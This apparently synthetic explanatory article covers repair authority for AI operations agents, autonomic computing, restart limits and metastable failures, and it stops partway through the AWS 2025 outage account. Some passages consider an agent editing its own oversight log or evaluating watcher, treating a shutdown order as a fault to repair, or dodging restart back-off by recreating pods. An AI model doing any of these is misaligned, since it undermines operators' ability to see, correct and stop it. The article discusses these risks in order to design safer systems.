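# How much authority AI agents should have to repair their own infrastructure

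## What self-repair is and what an agent might repair

Self-repair, which engineers also call self-healing, is a computer system's ability to detect a fault in itself, find the cause and correct it with little or no human help. In its simplest form, one program detects that another has crashed and restarts it. Companies now give this work to AI agents built on language models, called operations agents, which diagnose and fix failures in running computer systems. Such an agent can read an unfamiliar error message and write a command to deal with it. It may have access to the systems that keep it running and the ones that let people see what it does. An agent's repair authority is what it may change when it judges that something is broken, and whether it must ask first.

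### Autonomic computing and its loop

The idea of a system that looks after itself took its modern form at IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's director of research, told the US National Academy of Engineering that complexity had become the industry's main obstacle. IBM called its answer "autonomic computing", after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In IBM's overview of the programme, *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) attributed about 40 per cent of computer outages to operator error. They said operators erred because they were making decisions in seconds about systems too complex to understand, not because they were poorly trained.

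In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) described computing systems that manage themselves according to high-level objectives set by administrators. Such systems would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves. Healing means detecting, diagnosing and repairing localised problems caused by software bugs or failing hardware.

The basic unit of the design pairs a managed element, which could be a disk, a database or a whole application, with an "autonomic manager" that looks after it. The manager runs a loop of four stages, and all four draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system:

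- Monitoring collects events through sensors and groups related events into a symptom. 
- Analysis examines the symptom and determines whether anything needs to change. If so, it requests an action, as the slides in IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) explain.
- Planning turns the requested action into a series of steps.
- Execution carries out the steps through "effectors", the commands and interfaces that can alter the managed element.

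Then monitoring begins again. According to O'Reilly's *Foundations of Autonomic Computing*, the loop takes corrective action when a resource's current state differs from its desired state, the recorded description of how a system should be. Any process that repeatedly compares the actual state with the desired one and acts to correct any difference is a repair loop.

Kephart and Chess illustrate self-repair with an upgrade to an accounting system. The system installs five new software modules and runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. In the article's drawing, the new version shows $102.98 where the old one showed $1,102.98. Within minutes the tests find faulty output in three of the five modules, and the system automatically restores the old version before the cause is known. A diagnostic component then uses log files and a map of module dependencies,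 held in the system's shared knowledge, to infer which of the three modules is to blame. It sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs the module.

This kind of loop depends heavily on the desired state people give it. Kephart and Chess expected automation to reduce human error overall but magnify any errors people make in specifying goals, because a wrong policy acts indirectly and is hard to trace. They therefore wanted autonomic systems to check incoming goals for danger or inconsistency and, if those checks missed a problem, to fall back on built-in standards of acceptable behaviour. This safeguard gives a machine some licence to set aside human instructions, which is useful when someone makes a typing error but could also lead it to disregard an instruction to stop.

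Operations agents fit into the same loop. *AI-driven self-healing across the edge–cloud continuum* (Bonilla, Diaz-de-Arcaya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 99 studies and placed language models mainly in the loop's later stages, where agents choose the remedy during planning and specially trained models write software patches during execution. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that cloud operations suit agents fairly well because the tasks are structured and repetitive, cloud providers document their services at length, and the outcome is easier to check than that of most programming work.

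A language model widens the range of repairs an agent can attempt. The self-healing system of 2003 would match its diagnosis against known patches and alert a programmer if it found none. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) can execute any action available through the command line of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that the same symptom may lead the agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. An engineer can read a fixed restart rule and list everything it could do, but for an agent with access to a whole command line, the only comparable list is its permissions.

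### The nightly batch jobs

Suppose a retailer runs batch jobs every night, unattended programs that update the stock records and send out invoices. An operations agent starts the jobs, reads their error messages and gives commands to fix whatever fails. The retailer also runs a watcher, a program that checks whether jobs or machines are healthy and restarts, replaces or reports any that aren't. This watcher restarts jobs that have stopped making progress.

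A separate log records every command the agent gives. The operations team reads it to find out what the agent did overnight. An engineer on duty can also issue a stop order, which is an instruction from an authorised person to halt an agent or process.

### Four targets of repair

The jobs themselves are the most ordinary target. If the invoicing job runs out of memory, for example, the agent might restart it with more memory. If the repair is wrong, invoices go out late or twice, and the team can see the damage in the invoices.

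Watchers can also fail. The retailer's watcher might crash, or it might keep restarting healthy jobs because its time limit is too short for the end-of-month run. A change to the watcher affects every job it covers, including jobs that had nothing wrong with them. Kephart and Chess called such programs sentinels and suggested building them as autonomic elements, which would give the watchers their own managers.

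The agent's harness is the software around the model that makes it an agent: its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The retailer's agent might find that one of its tools no longer works and replace it, or decide that an instruction is out of date and rewrite it. Such repairs change how the agent will carry out later ones. AWS DevOps Agent, an operations agent sold by Amazon's cloud business, already does a mild version of this. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent maintains a memory of how the customer's systems fit together and which ways of using its tools work. Since September 2026 it has also recorded a "reflection" when an operator corrects one of its investigations, to avoid repeating the mistake when the same alarm next goes off.

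The last thing an agent might repair is the equipment people use to oversee and stop it. An oversight monitor is a log, alarm, reviewer or test meant to let people see and judge what the agent does. For the retailer, the equipment includes the command log, which is an oversight monitor, and whatever mechanism carries a stop order to the agent. The AWS product also has an oversight monitor, a journal of every reasoning step and action. The agent cannot modify an entry after recording it, which AWS presents as a defence against attackers who plant instructions in the agent's data and want it to hide the results. For logs that matter to regulators, AWS points customers to immutable storage.

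A watcher and an oversight monitor can be the same kind of software. Both may read the same stream of events, apply a threshold and raise an alarm. They differ in who relies on the output, and for what. Suppose the retailer's watcher hangs and the agent restarts it ten minutes later. A few stuck jobs wait an extra ten minutes, and then the watcher works as well as before. If the command log hangs for the same ten minutes, a restart also brings it back, but the record of what the agent did in that time is missing, and no later repair can recover it unless someone kept a second copy. Both repairs would pass a simple health check. The team also has reason to care who restarted the log, since it keeps the log so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

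The watcher's purpose can change without any change to its code. If the team starts judging the agent by the number of restarts the watcher counts, the watcher also becomes an oversight monitor, and an agent that adjusts the watcher's time limit is altering its own evaluation.

Permission systems do not necessarily follow this line. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the standard policy that caps what the AWS agent may change, excludes nine groups of actions concerning accounts, identities, credentials and resource sharing. It does not exclude the services that hold logs and alarms. AWS also limits the agent to a shorter list of supported actions, and the agent refuses to delete resources. Even so, a retailer that wants to be certain its command log is out of the agent's reach would do well to write a narrower policy, because AWS cannot know which of a customer's logs exist to check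 on the agent.

### The steps of repair authority

IBM expected people to hand over authority gradually. Kephart and Chess predicted that automated functions would at first only collect information, later advise, and eventually make and act on lower-level decisions as people came to trust them more. Ganek and Corbi set out five levels of maturity for a whole organisation, from "basic", where staff manage each component by hand, to "autonomic", where business policy governs the system and people step in to change the objectives. For a single agent, a more useful question is what it may do when it finds a fault.

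| Step | What the agent may do | When a nightly job is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read logs and measurements | Notes that the job is stuck |
| Propose | Recommend a repair for a person to carry out | Recommends a restart with more memory |
| Act after approval | Carry out the repair once an authorised person agrees | Restarts the job when the engineer on duty approves |
| Act and report | Repair at once and tell people afterwards | Restarts the job and lists the restart in the morning report |
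| Change the rules of repair | Alter what counts as broken, which repairs are available or when to ask | Lengthens the time after which a job counts as stuck |

Most of these steps are available in commercial products. Microsoft offers a read-only mode for agents that never act. The AWS agent was at the "propose" step until August 2026. Until then, it could open a support ticket, but none of its built-in tools could change a customer's resources.

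Microsoft's *Run modes* distinguishes approval from permission. The mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, and the permissions determine whether it can access the resource. In "review" mode, the agent might report that a service is short of memory, propose a restart and warn of a minute's downtime. Only designated administrators can approve the proposal. Changes to Azure infrastructure need this approval, but the agent can send emails and chat messages without it unless the customer adds further controls.

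When an operator approves a change, AWS gives the agent temporary credentials that cover only that operation and those resources. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested this on two staged faults. In the first, Takayama deleted the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and drew up a plan, but couldn't carry it out because the command it needed wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a broken network route. After Takayama approved the change, the agent added the route and the application recovered.

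IBM planned from the beginning for software to act first and report afterwards. Ganek and Corbi imagined an application server that freezes for several seconds at a time and loses sales. The software compares live readings with past problems, finds that the memory caches are probably too small, resets them without interrupting the service and sends the administrator a report. Microsoft's "autonomous" mode works the same way. Microsoft advises customers to begin in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then let it make the types of repair they always approve without asking. It recommends review mode for incidents in production systems, but new incident response plans default to autonomous, so customers who want review have to select it.

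Letting an agent change the rules gives it more authority than the other steps do, because a rule change affects every later repair and the agent could change the rule about when to ask a person. Even at IBM's highest level, people kept control of the objectives. Kephart and Chess warned that an attacker who altered a system's policies would gain far more leverage than in an ordinary system. A mistaken agent would have the same leverage. AWS's agent, for example, will not alter permission boundaries, the settings that cap what a role may do, even if the role's policy allows the change and an operator approves it. According to Takayama, this is because the boundaries exist to constrain the agent.

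An agent can have different levels of authority over different targets. Microsoft's customers set the mode separately for each response plan and scheduled task, and the retailer could let its agent restart jobs freely but only propose changes to the watcher.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let those responsible for it correct it or shut it down. It matters for repair because an agent whose job is to restart whatever has stopped may treat an ordered shutdown as another fault to repair.

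### Why the question is now practical

In 2026 operations agents moved from giving advice to making changes. AWS put its agent on general release in March and said trial customers had reported resolving incidents in up to 75 per cent less time. On 25 August it let the agent change customers' resources, with the feature switched off by default. AWS's *Document history* shows that by 2 December the documentation called the product AWS Ops Agent and covered repair plans that run one stage at a time, including how to stop a plan and roll back its changes. Customers of these products already have to decide what an agent may repair and whom it must ask, but the research gives them limited help. Bonilla and colleagues found that the field had shifted from monitoring systems to repairing them, often without tests rigorous enough to show that an AI-written repair introduces no new faults or security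 holes.

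## How conventional systems repair themselves, and the limits built into them

Most automatic repair happens without a diagnosis. When a program crashes or stops responding, a monitoring program restarts it, and engineers look for the cause later. This often works because many faults depend on temporary conditions that a restart clears, such as two operations colliding or a program slowly using up memory. Engineers also have little choice. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) cites research showing that up to 80 per cent of the bugs that appear in running systems have no fix available at the time.

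A monitor that can't identify the cause of a failure can't determine when a restart would be pointless or harmful. Engineers therefore design systems to try the mildest repair that might work first, and they limit how many repairs a system can make before it has to slow down or stop.

### From a retry to a new machine

The mildest repair is a retry, in which a program that gets no answer sends the same request again. This is safe only if carrying out the request twice does no harm. The retailer's stock job can read a price twice, but if the invoicing job repeats a request to send an invoice, the customer may get two. Candea and colleagues tried retries on an online auction site while one of its components restarted. The server instructed customers' browsers to try again after two seconds, which hid about half of the failures. Failed searches by category fell from 31 to 15. When the server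 also delayed the restart by a fifth of a second to let requests already under way finish, none of those searches failed.

If retries don't help, the next step is a restart. The usual method restarts the whole process, but a "microreboot" restarts one component and leaves the rest running. To make this safe, Candea and colleagues rebuilt the auction software so that bids, accounts and login sessions were stored outside the components, in separate stores. They then simulated 500 customers on one server and injected three faults, ten minutes apart. A full restart took 19 seconds, while restarting one component took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. Across the three faults, 11,752 requests failed with full restarts and 233 with microreboots.

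Restarts could not undo every kind of damage. When the experimenters injected wrong but plausible values, such as by swapping two users' ID numbers, a restart got the site working again but left errors in the database that someone had to correct by hand. The site would still have passed a health check that only tests whether it responds.

A small restart can also disturb more of a system than it used to. Large online systems now often consist of hundreds or thousands of small programs, or services, that call one another. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) examined records from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, and found that restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and as many as 177.

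Failover moves the work to a spare machine, or to others that already share the load. The service keeps running while the faulty machine restarts, provided the other machines have enough spare capacity. Candea and colleagues doubled the number of customers per server and then made one server fail. During the failed server's full restart, 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds in a cluster of two servers, compared with nine requests in a cluster of eight.

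The most forceful repair is to replace the machine. Kubernetes is widely used open-source software that runs programs across many machines, and a related project, Cluster API, manages the machines themselves. According to the project's *Configure a MachineHealthCheck*, Cluster API by default replaces a machine that stays unhealthy for a set time. Replacement works for faults that a restart can't fix, such as a failing disk, but anything stored only on the old machine is lost.

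Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) point out in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* that recovery can fail. A system therefore needs a rule for what to try next. The auction site's recovery program restarted progressively larger parts, from single components up to the operating system, and called a human administrator if nothing worked. It also called an administrator when the same failures kept coming back, to avoid rebooting forever.

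### Why fast repair can matter as much as rare failure

Availability is the share of time that a system is working. Engineers calculate it from the mean time to failure (MTTF), which is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Suppose a web shop runs for 30 days, or 720 hours, between failures and takes an hour to repair. Its availability is 720/721, or 99.86 per cent. Doubling the time between failures raises this to 99.93 per cent. Halving the repair time has the same effect, because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. If the repair takes one minute, availability reaches 99.998 per cent. To match that with one-hour repairs, the shop would have to run for almost five years between failures.

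Candea and colleagues made a similar calculation in failed requests. They took a cluster of 24 servers that handles 53.3 billion requests a year. The cluster must complete 99.9999 per cent of them, roughly the standard of a telephone exchange, so no more than about 53,300 can fail each year.

| Repair | Failed requests per failure | Failures allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole process, with failover | 2,280 | 23 |
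| Restart one component, with failover | 162 | 329 |
| Restart one component, without failover | 78 | 683 |

They argued that it is easier to write software that is allowed to fail almost twice a day than software that is allowed to fail only once every two weeks. The figures are extrapolated from short laboratory runs, and the last row applies a result from a single server to a whole cluster, but the gap between 23 and 683 failures a year is large enough that even substantial errors would not close it.

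Repairs that lose fewer requests also make false alarms less harmful. A microreboot lost 78 requests on average, and a full restart lost 3,917. If 98 per cent of a watcher's alarms were false, it would order 49 needless microreboots for every useful one and lose 3,900 requests in all. That is still slightly fewer than a watcher with no false alarms would lose by restarting the whole process once. This depends on restarts staying local. If each one disturbs eight services, as in the Alibaba records, 49 needless restarts could do considerable damage.

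The same reasoning counts against a long diagnosis. In the auction experiment, 102 requests failed during the first second of waiting, more than would have failed during an average microreboot. Bindschaedler found that Kubernetes restored services behind the entry point of a test application in about 10 seconds, while a repair planned by AI agents took about 23 seconds. The agents used GPT-4, now an old model, and Bindschaedler had not tried to make them faster. Even so, a simple restart is hard to beat when it works, so an operations agent is most useful for failures that a restart doesn't fix.

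### Limits on repeated restarts

A restart does not fix a program that crashes every time it starts, for example because of a configuration mistake. A watcher with no limit on restarts would restart it indefinitely.

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, limits how often a failed process can be restarted. Each process has a supervisor that restarts it when it dies, and most supervisors have another supervisor above them. According to the official guide, *Supervisor Behaviour*, a supervisor allows one restart in any five seconds by default. If a second is needed within that time, it shuts down all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts the whole group or shuts down too, so a fault that a small restart can't clear leads to a larger restart.

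The number of restarts and the length of the period both matter. With a limit of ten restarts in one second, a process can restart ten times a second forever and fill the logs with crash reports. A limit of five in 30 seconds allows a quick burst but limits the long-run rate to one every six seconds. Limits at different levels multiply. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a crashing process below them will restart 100 times before the top supervisor gives up, which the guide calls "probably excessive".

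Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. When a container keeps crashing, Kubernetes waits longer before each restart. According to *Pod Lifecycle*, from the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, it restarts a container immediately after the first crash, then waits 10 seconds before the next restart, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes. The delay resets if the container runs for ten minutes without trouble. *KEP-5593*, a Kubernetes design proposal, says the purpose is to prevent a misbehaving container from starving the program that manages all the containers on its machine of resources.

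This growing delay, called back-off, protects the machine but doesn't end the loop, so a person has to notice the problem and fix it. A container that crashes the moment it starts will still restart nearly 300 times a day. One that runs for 11 minutes before each crash never builds up a delay, because every crash counts as the first.

The limit is also easy to get around. Back-off applies to restarts within the same pod, the unit in which Kubernetes groups containers. If an operator or an operations agent deletes the pod and creates another, the new pod starts with no accumulated delay. Administrators can also lower the maximum delay on a machine to as little as one second. An agent with permission to do either can avoid the limit without breaking its rules.

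### The false-alarm sum

Limits on restarts apply to one program or group of programs at a time. They offer little protection against a watcher that wrongly restarts many machines, since it may restart each one only once and so stay within the limits.

A watcher that checks each of 10,000 machines every minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If one check in 100,000 wrongly marks a healthy machine as failed, and the watcher restarts every machine marked as failed, it restarts healthy machines 144 times a day.

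The usual remedy is to wait for several failures in a row. Kubernetes, for instance, restarts a container only when its failed health checks exceed a set limit. If each check has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance that three consecutive checks are all false alarms is one in a million billion. A watcher that requires three consecutive failures would then remove a healthy machine from the fleet about once in 190,000 years, but it would take two minutes longer to respond to a real failure.

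Errors are rarely that independent. A congested network link can make a healthy machine miss several checks in a row. Suppose 144 healthy machines a day fail a first check, and each of the next two checks then has a 50% chance of failing too. The watcher would still restart 36 healthy machines a day.

Repeated checks don't help if the checker is broken. If a faulty update makes it report every machine as failed, all 10,000 machines will fail three checks within three minutes, and the watcher will restart the entire fleet. Requiring ten failures would only delay this by seven minutes. A fleet-wide cap on restarts uses a better warning sign, the number of machines that appear to have failed at once.

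### Caps on a whole fleet

Cluster API can replace unhealthy machines automatically, and users can set a number or percentage of unhealthy machines above which it stops. With 25 machines and a limit of 40 per cent, it replaces unhealthy machines while there are 10 or fewer, but replaces none if there are 11 or more. The limit is optional, and 40 per cent is the documentation's example, not a default.

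A cap this high would stop the broken checker from condemning all 10,000 machines, but would still let it replace 4,000 if it condemned only those. A company that needs 80 per cent of its fleet to serve its customers should set the cap well below 20 per cent. However, a low cap also stops repair when many machines really have failed, for example after a power cut. The number of condemned machines can be the same in either case, so a person has to find out whether the machines have failed or the checker is broken.

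Cluster API has stricter rules for the machines that run a cluster's own management software. It must finish one replacement before starting another, and it must not remove a machine if that would leave the cluster's database without a majority of its members. These rules can block a needed repair. For example, if the program that manages containers fails on the machine hosting the database's leader, Cluster API can't complete its safety checks and doesn't start the replacement. According to the documentation, users should then transfer the leadership and delete the machine by hand. Yet by default, Cluster API doesn't limit repeated attempts to replace these machines or pause between them.

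### Microsoft's Autopilot

Isard, in *Autopilot* (2007), describes how Microsoft combined several of these limits in the system that ran its search engine's data centres. Its largest clusters contained tens of thousands of computers. Programs called watchdogs tested them, and any one watchdog could mark a computer as faulty. Autopilot then had four possible responses:

- do nothing, which might suit a computer with a single application fault after weeks without trouble
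- reboot the computer
- reimage it, which means wiping its disks and reinstalling the operating system
- mark it for replacement, which happened at once after a fatal disk error

If a computer had repeated errors within a short time, Autopilot moved towards the more drastic responses. After a repair, the computer stayed on probation until it had run without errors for long enough to count as healthy again. If that took too long, Autopilot tried another repair.

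The parts of Autopilot that found faults reported them to a central component, the Device Manager, instead of deciding what to do themselves. The Device Manager could see the whole cluster and limited how many computers were under repair at once. Isard says this was to prevent a faulty watchdog from rebooting every computer in a cluster simultaneously.

Unlike Cluster API's cap, this kind of limit slows mistaken repairs without stopping them. If a fleet of 10,000 machines allows 100 repairs at a time and each takes ten minutes, a broken checker could still put the whole fleet through repair in about 17 hours. That gives engineers time to step in during a working day, but perhaps not over a weekend.

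The search engine had a better defence against false alarms than repeating the same check. Every web server kept its own record of which computers answered its real queries slowly or not at all. A monitor reported a computer to Autopilot only when the servers' records agreed, and Isard says this produced very few false alarms. A fault in one server or its network connection could not cause a false alarm, though a bug shared by all the servers still could have.

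Microsoft also treated changes to the system as possible faults. Autopilot installed new software group by group, limited how many groups of computers could change at once, and put the affected computers on probation. If too few recovered in time, it restored the old version everywhere. Even small configuration changes went through this process.

Microsoft reported that its most efficient services needed only one operations employee for many thousands of computers, and that no major outage of a customer-facing service had been directly attributable to an Autopilot failure. Autopilot's first version had a weakness that matters for any agent allowed to wipe a disk. It made repairs without warning the applications, and those that stored several copies of their data sometimes needed a chance to rescue a surviving copy before Autopilot erased it.

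Facebook introduced a similar system, FBAR (Facebook Auto-Remediation), in 2011. When a disk fails in a web server, FBAR takes the server out of service and requests a new part. A technician replaces the disk, and FBAR tests the server and returns it to service. In an early account, Facebook said that two engineers maintained FBAR, which managed more than half of the company's infrastructure and did the work of about 200 administrators. Facebook (2020) later described limits on how many servers could be under repair at once, so that enough remained to run its services.

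Both companies' limits protect the remaining capacity during repairs. Isard warns that a system can also lose capacity by mistaking overload for failure. If a watchdog removes a computer that is merely busy, its work passes to the others, which become busier and may be removed in turn until the whole application stops. The result can be a metastable failure, which sustains itself after its trigger has passed.

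## Why repair loops run away

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the name "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and observed that such failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Huang, Isaacs and colleagues (2022) searched published incident reports and found 22 cases at 11 organisations. They attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures.

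Repairs often keep these failures going by adding work to an already overloaded system, as when a program resends a request or a monitoring program replaces a slow machine. Runaway repair occurs when repairs cause faults that trigger more repairs. Restart limits only partly protect against this, because the problem usually comes from how several components interact.

### A retry storm in numbers

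Even a repair as mild as resending a request can run away. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Customers normally send 30 new requests per step, which leaves room for five more. A client program keeps a list of unanswered requests and resends each one every four steps.

Suppose a surge leaves a backlog of unanswered requests. In an average step, the client resends a quarter of them:

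| Unanswered requests | Resent per step | Total reaching the server | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 33 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | −5 |

With 20 unanswered requests, resending uses all the spare capacity. Above 20, work arrives faster than the server can do it, so the backlog grows and the client resends even more. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use the same threshold, which they calculate by multiplying the spare capacity by the time between retries: (35 − 30) × 4 = 20.

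This simplification assumes that the client is already resending the whole backlog at an even rate. The simulated server answers requests in order of arrival, so a short queue causes no resending. A request that joins a queue of 100 waits about three steps and gets its answer before the four-step timer runs out. The server clears that queue in about 20 steps, using its five units of spare capacity. Once the queue passes about 140 requests, which is four steps' work, the client sends every new request at least twice, so at normal load about 60 requests a step reach a server that can handle 35.

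The two simulation runs had the same server, settings and normal load, but their surges fell on opposite sides of the tipping point. After the "safe shock", the system returned to normal, and the server briefly answered more requests than usual because customers were sending more. After the "unsafe shock", unanswered requests kept piling up even though customers had gone back to sending 30 a step. The server was working at full capacity, but it spent more and more of its time on copies of requests it had already answered.

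The standard response to overload is to reject some customers' requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that changing the order of the work is better. If the client waits longer before each successive retry, as Kubernetes does before restarts, the server has time to catch up. Alternatively, the server can queue new requests and retries separately and answer the new requests first, which avoids the extra waiting. Capping the number of retries does not remove the danger of a runaway loop.

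More capacity also helps. A server that could handle 40 requests a step instead of 35 would have twice the spare capacity, which would double the threshold. But spare capacity costs money even when nobody needs it. Charapko's *It Is OK to Be Metastable* argues that large systems would need too much of it to stay out of danger entirely. The paper recommends accepting the vulnerability, designing systems to withstand likely triggers and protecting the weakest components.

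### How stabilising components destabilise one another

Earlier work described metastable failures mainly as overload that sustains itself because something keeps adding load or reducing capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the design fault behind them lies in the combination of components, each of which would recover if left alone. After a disturbance, each component destabilises another by trying to stabilise itself. In the retry storm, the client resends requests to clear its list of unanswered ones, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue, but this barely shortens the client's list because the queue is full of copies.

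They make the idea precise with a potential function, a number that measures how far a component is from a good state. It must meet two conditions:

- The potential is zero when the component is in a good state, and only then.
- None of the component's own actions can increase it.

For a server that has Q queued requests and can serve s per step, the potential is max(0, Q − s), the number of requests left over after one step. For a client with P unanswered requests, it is max(0, P − 20). Serving requests never raises the server's potential, and neither do retries raise the client's own. Only events outside a component can raise its potential.

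A component is stabilising if its potential falls to zero and stays there as long as its surroundings are favourable. For the server, this means that fewer than 35 requests and retries arrive in each step. For the client, it means receiving more answers than new requests. However, each is part of the other's surroundings. An action is destabilising if it can raise another component's potential, or fail to lower it when it is above zero. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each one can destabilise the next.

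A repair loop's potential measures the gap between the actual and desired state. A metastable fault is therefore a set of repair loops that can widen one another's gaps, or at least keep them from closing.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure can't happen without a metastable fault, as long as the components can settle down together. But a fault doesn't always lead to a failure, because the components also take actions that help one another, and the outcome depends on which actions happen first. If enough helpful actions happen first, one component settles, which makes it easier for the next to settle.

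Engineers can use the proof to check a system by examining its components in pairs, listing the actions by which one might destabilise another, and seeing whether these form a circle. The check works only if the potential functions include everything that matters. The paper recounts an earlier incident in which an air-conditioning failure caused a server to overheat. A program that managed temperatures put the server to sleep. The load balancer, which shares work among servers, treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, so it overheated again. The two programs affected each other through temperature, which designers rarely include in their models.

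The retailer from the earlier example could build such a circle without noticing. Suppose all its nightly jobs use one database, and the watcher restarts any job that makes no progress for ten minutes. One night the database is slow, so the jobs stall and the watcher restarts them. The restarted jobs repeat work, which slows the database further. An operations agent that also restarts stalled jobs would make this worse. Requiring approval might not help much, because an engineer who is asked about one stuck job at a time could reasonably approve every restart.

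### A cluster manager that put its workers to sleep

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a real example in an internal report from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers, or workers, active. Each active worker sent it a regular signal called a heartbeat. If a heartbeat didn't arrive in time, the manager ordered the worker to sleep and woke an idle one to replace it.

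After some workers crashed, the number of active workers rose and fell repeatedly and never settled, even once the crashed workers had recovered. The cycle went like this:

1. The remaining workers took over the crashed workers' load and became too busy to send heartbeats on time.
2. The manager ordered the silent workers to sleep and woke replacements. Sleep took effect almost at once, but waking took longer, probably because the system had to set up virtual machines.
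3. In the meantime, even fewer workers carried the load. More of them missed heartbeats, and the manager put those to sleep as well.
4. When the replacements woke up, the old workers were asleep. The replacements became overloaded and missed their own heartbeats.

Nothing in the code of the manager or the workers pointed to the cause. Replacing a silent worker makes sense when the worker has crashed, but here the repair removed a working server when the system most needed it.

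The proposed remedy is to take stabilising actions first and keep destabilising ones provisional until the whole system is stable. In the redesigned manager, a silent worker keeps running while its replacement starts. If the manager has no idle worker to wake, it keeps the silent worker in service until it receives a heartbeat from that worker or finds a replacement.

The delay before putting a worker to sleep must be longer than the time needed to wake a worker plus the time allowed for a heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the heartbeat limit is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. Just over 60 seconds would give a worker's own replacement time to start, but more workers may miss their heartbeats in the next 10 seconds, and their replacements need time to start too.

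With this design, engineers only need to know that sleep commands reduce capacity and wake-up commands increase it. They don't need to know why the heartbeats are missing, which helps during an outage, when the cause is often still unknown.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that the new manager restores the minimum number of workers from any state that a temporary series of crashes might leave the system in. The proof assumes that all crashed workers eventually recover, that commands arrive reliably and that the minimum number of workers is enough to prevent overload. It applies to a simplified model of the incident, not to the platform's own software. The model also leaves out a risk of the delay, which is that a worker that is silent because it is malfunctioning harmfully, such as by corrupting data, keeps running for another minute or more.

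### Predicting how long recovery takes

According to Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, engineers cannot feasibly find these faults through testing unless they first narrow down the enormous number of possible settings. Much the same team developed a mathematical way to do so in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025). Their first example is a server that can process 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. In a simulation, requests surged to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended.

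Their model tracks how many requests are at the server and how many are waiting for a retry. It uses the rates at which requests arrive, finish and time out to calculate how likely each number is to go up or down next. The model, a continuous-time Markov chain, shows which way the system tends to move from any starting point and how long it takes on average to return to normal.

While the queue is short, both numbers tend to fall. At around 65 requests, many begin to time out, and both numbers tend to rise instead. The predicted recovery time therefore depends heavily on the queue's maximum length. It rises steadily as that maximum increases to about 75 requests, and steeply after that.

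The same calculation can compare remedies. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second, the model predicted a quick recovery and a simulation confirmed it. Longer queues and shorter timeouts slowed recovery. An engineer or an operations agent might well lengthen the queue because the server is dropping requests, or shorten the timeout because customers are waiting too long.

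A lightly loaded system can be vulnerable too. In another example, based on an industrial service, one server passed requests to a second and waited for the answers. The second server could process 2.8 requests per second, and only 0.5 per second arrived. The model took about 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour, even though the system looked stable at first glance. Alvaro and colleagues use this settling time as a stand-in for recovery time, which is hard to compute directly in such cases.

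The two groups define the failure differently. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reserve the term for a system that never settles permanently, while in the model of Alvaro and colleagues a full queue always drains eventually. If that takes four months, the difference matters little to a business waiting for the system to recover.

These predictions depend on careful calibration. The first version of the single-server model didn't match the simulator, so the researchers adjusted the model's arrival rate and timeout until it did. They treated the simulator as the truth, although it also simplifies a live service. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to this kind of model because it assumes that a system's next state depends only on the current counts. In their experience, history also matters because it affects the order in which work gets done. Their own tool instead simulates the system many times,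 starting from random shocks.

Alvaro and colleagues report that their method has let them find and reproduce these problems in industrial systems within hours instead of weeks. Drawing the map of tendencies takes milliseconds, but calculating recovery times can take several hours for the largest examples. A calculation that long is fast enough for setting limits in advance but too slow for choosing a repair during an outage.

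### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in one of AWS's repair loops started an outage in its Northern Virginia region that lasted more than 14 hours. Several other loops then made the outage worse or longer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the events in detail, using Pacific time throughout.

It began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which converts names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, too many to manage by hand, so a program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that updates can continue if one fails.

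One Enactor fell far behind the others. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* criticized AWS for not explaining why. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later explained the delay in a talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Enactors use a lock to take turns, and an Enactor that can't get the lock waits and tries again. The slow Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, which Howard called very unusual, while the Planner kept producing new plans.

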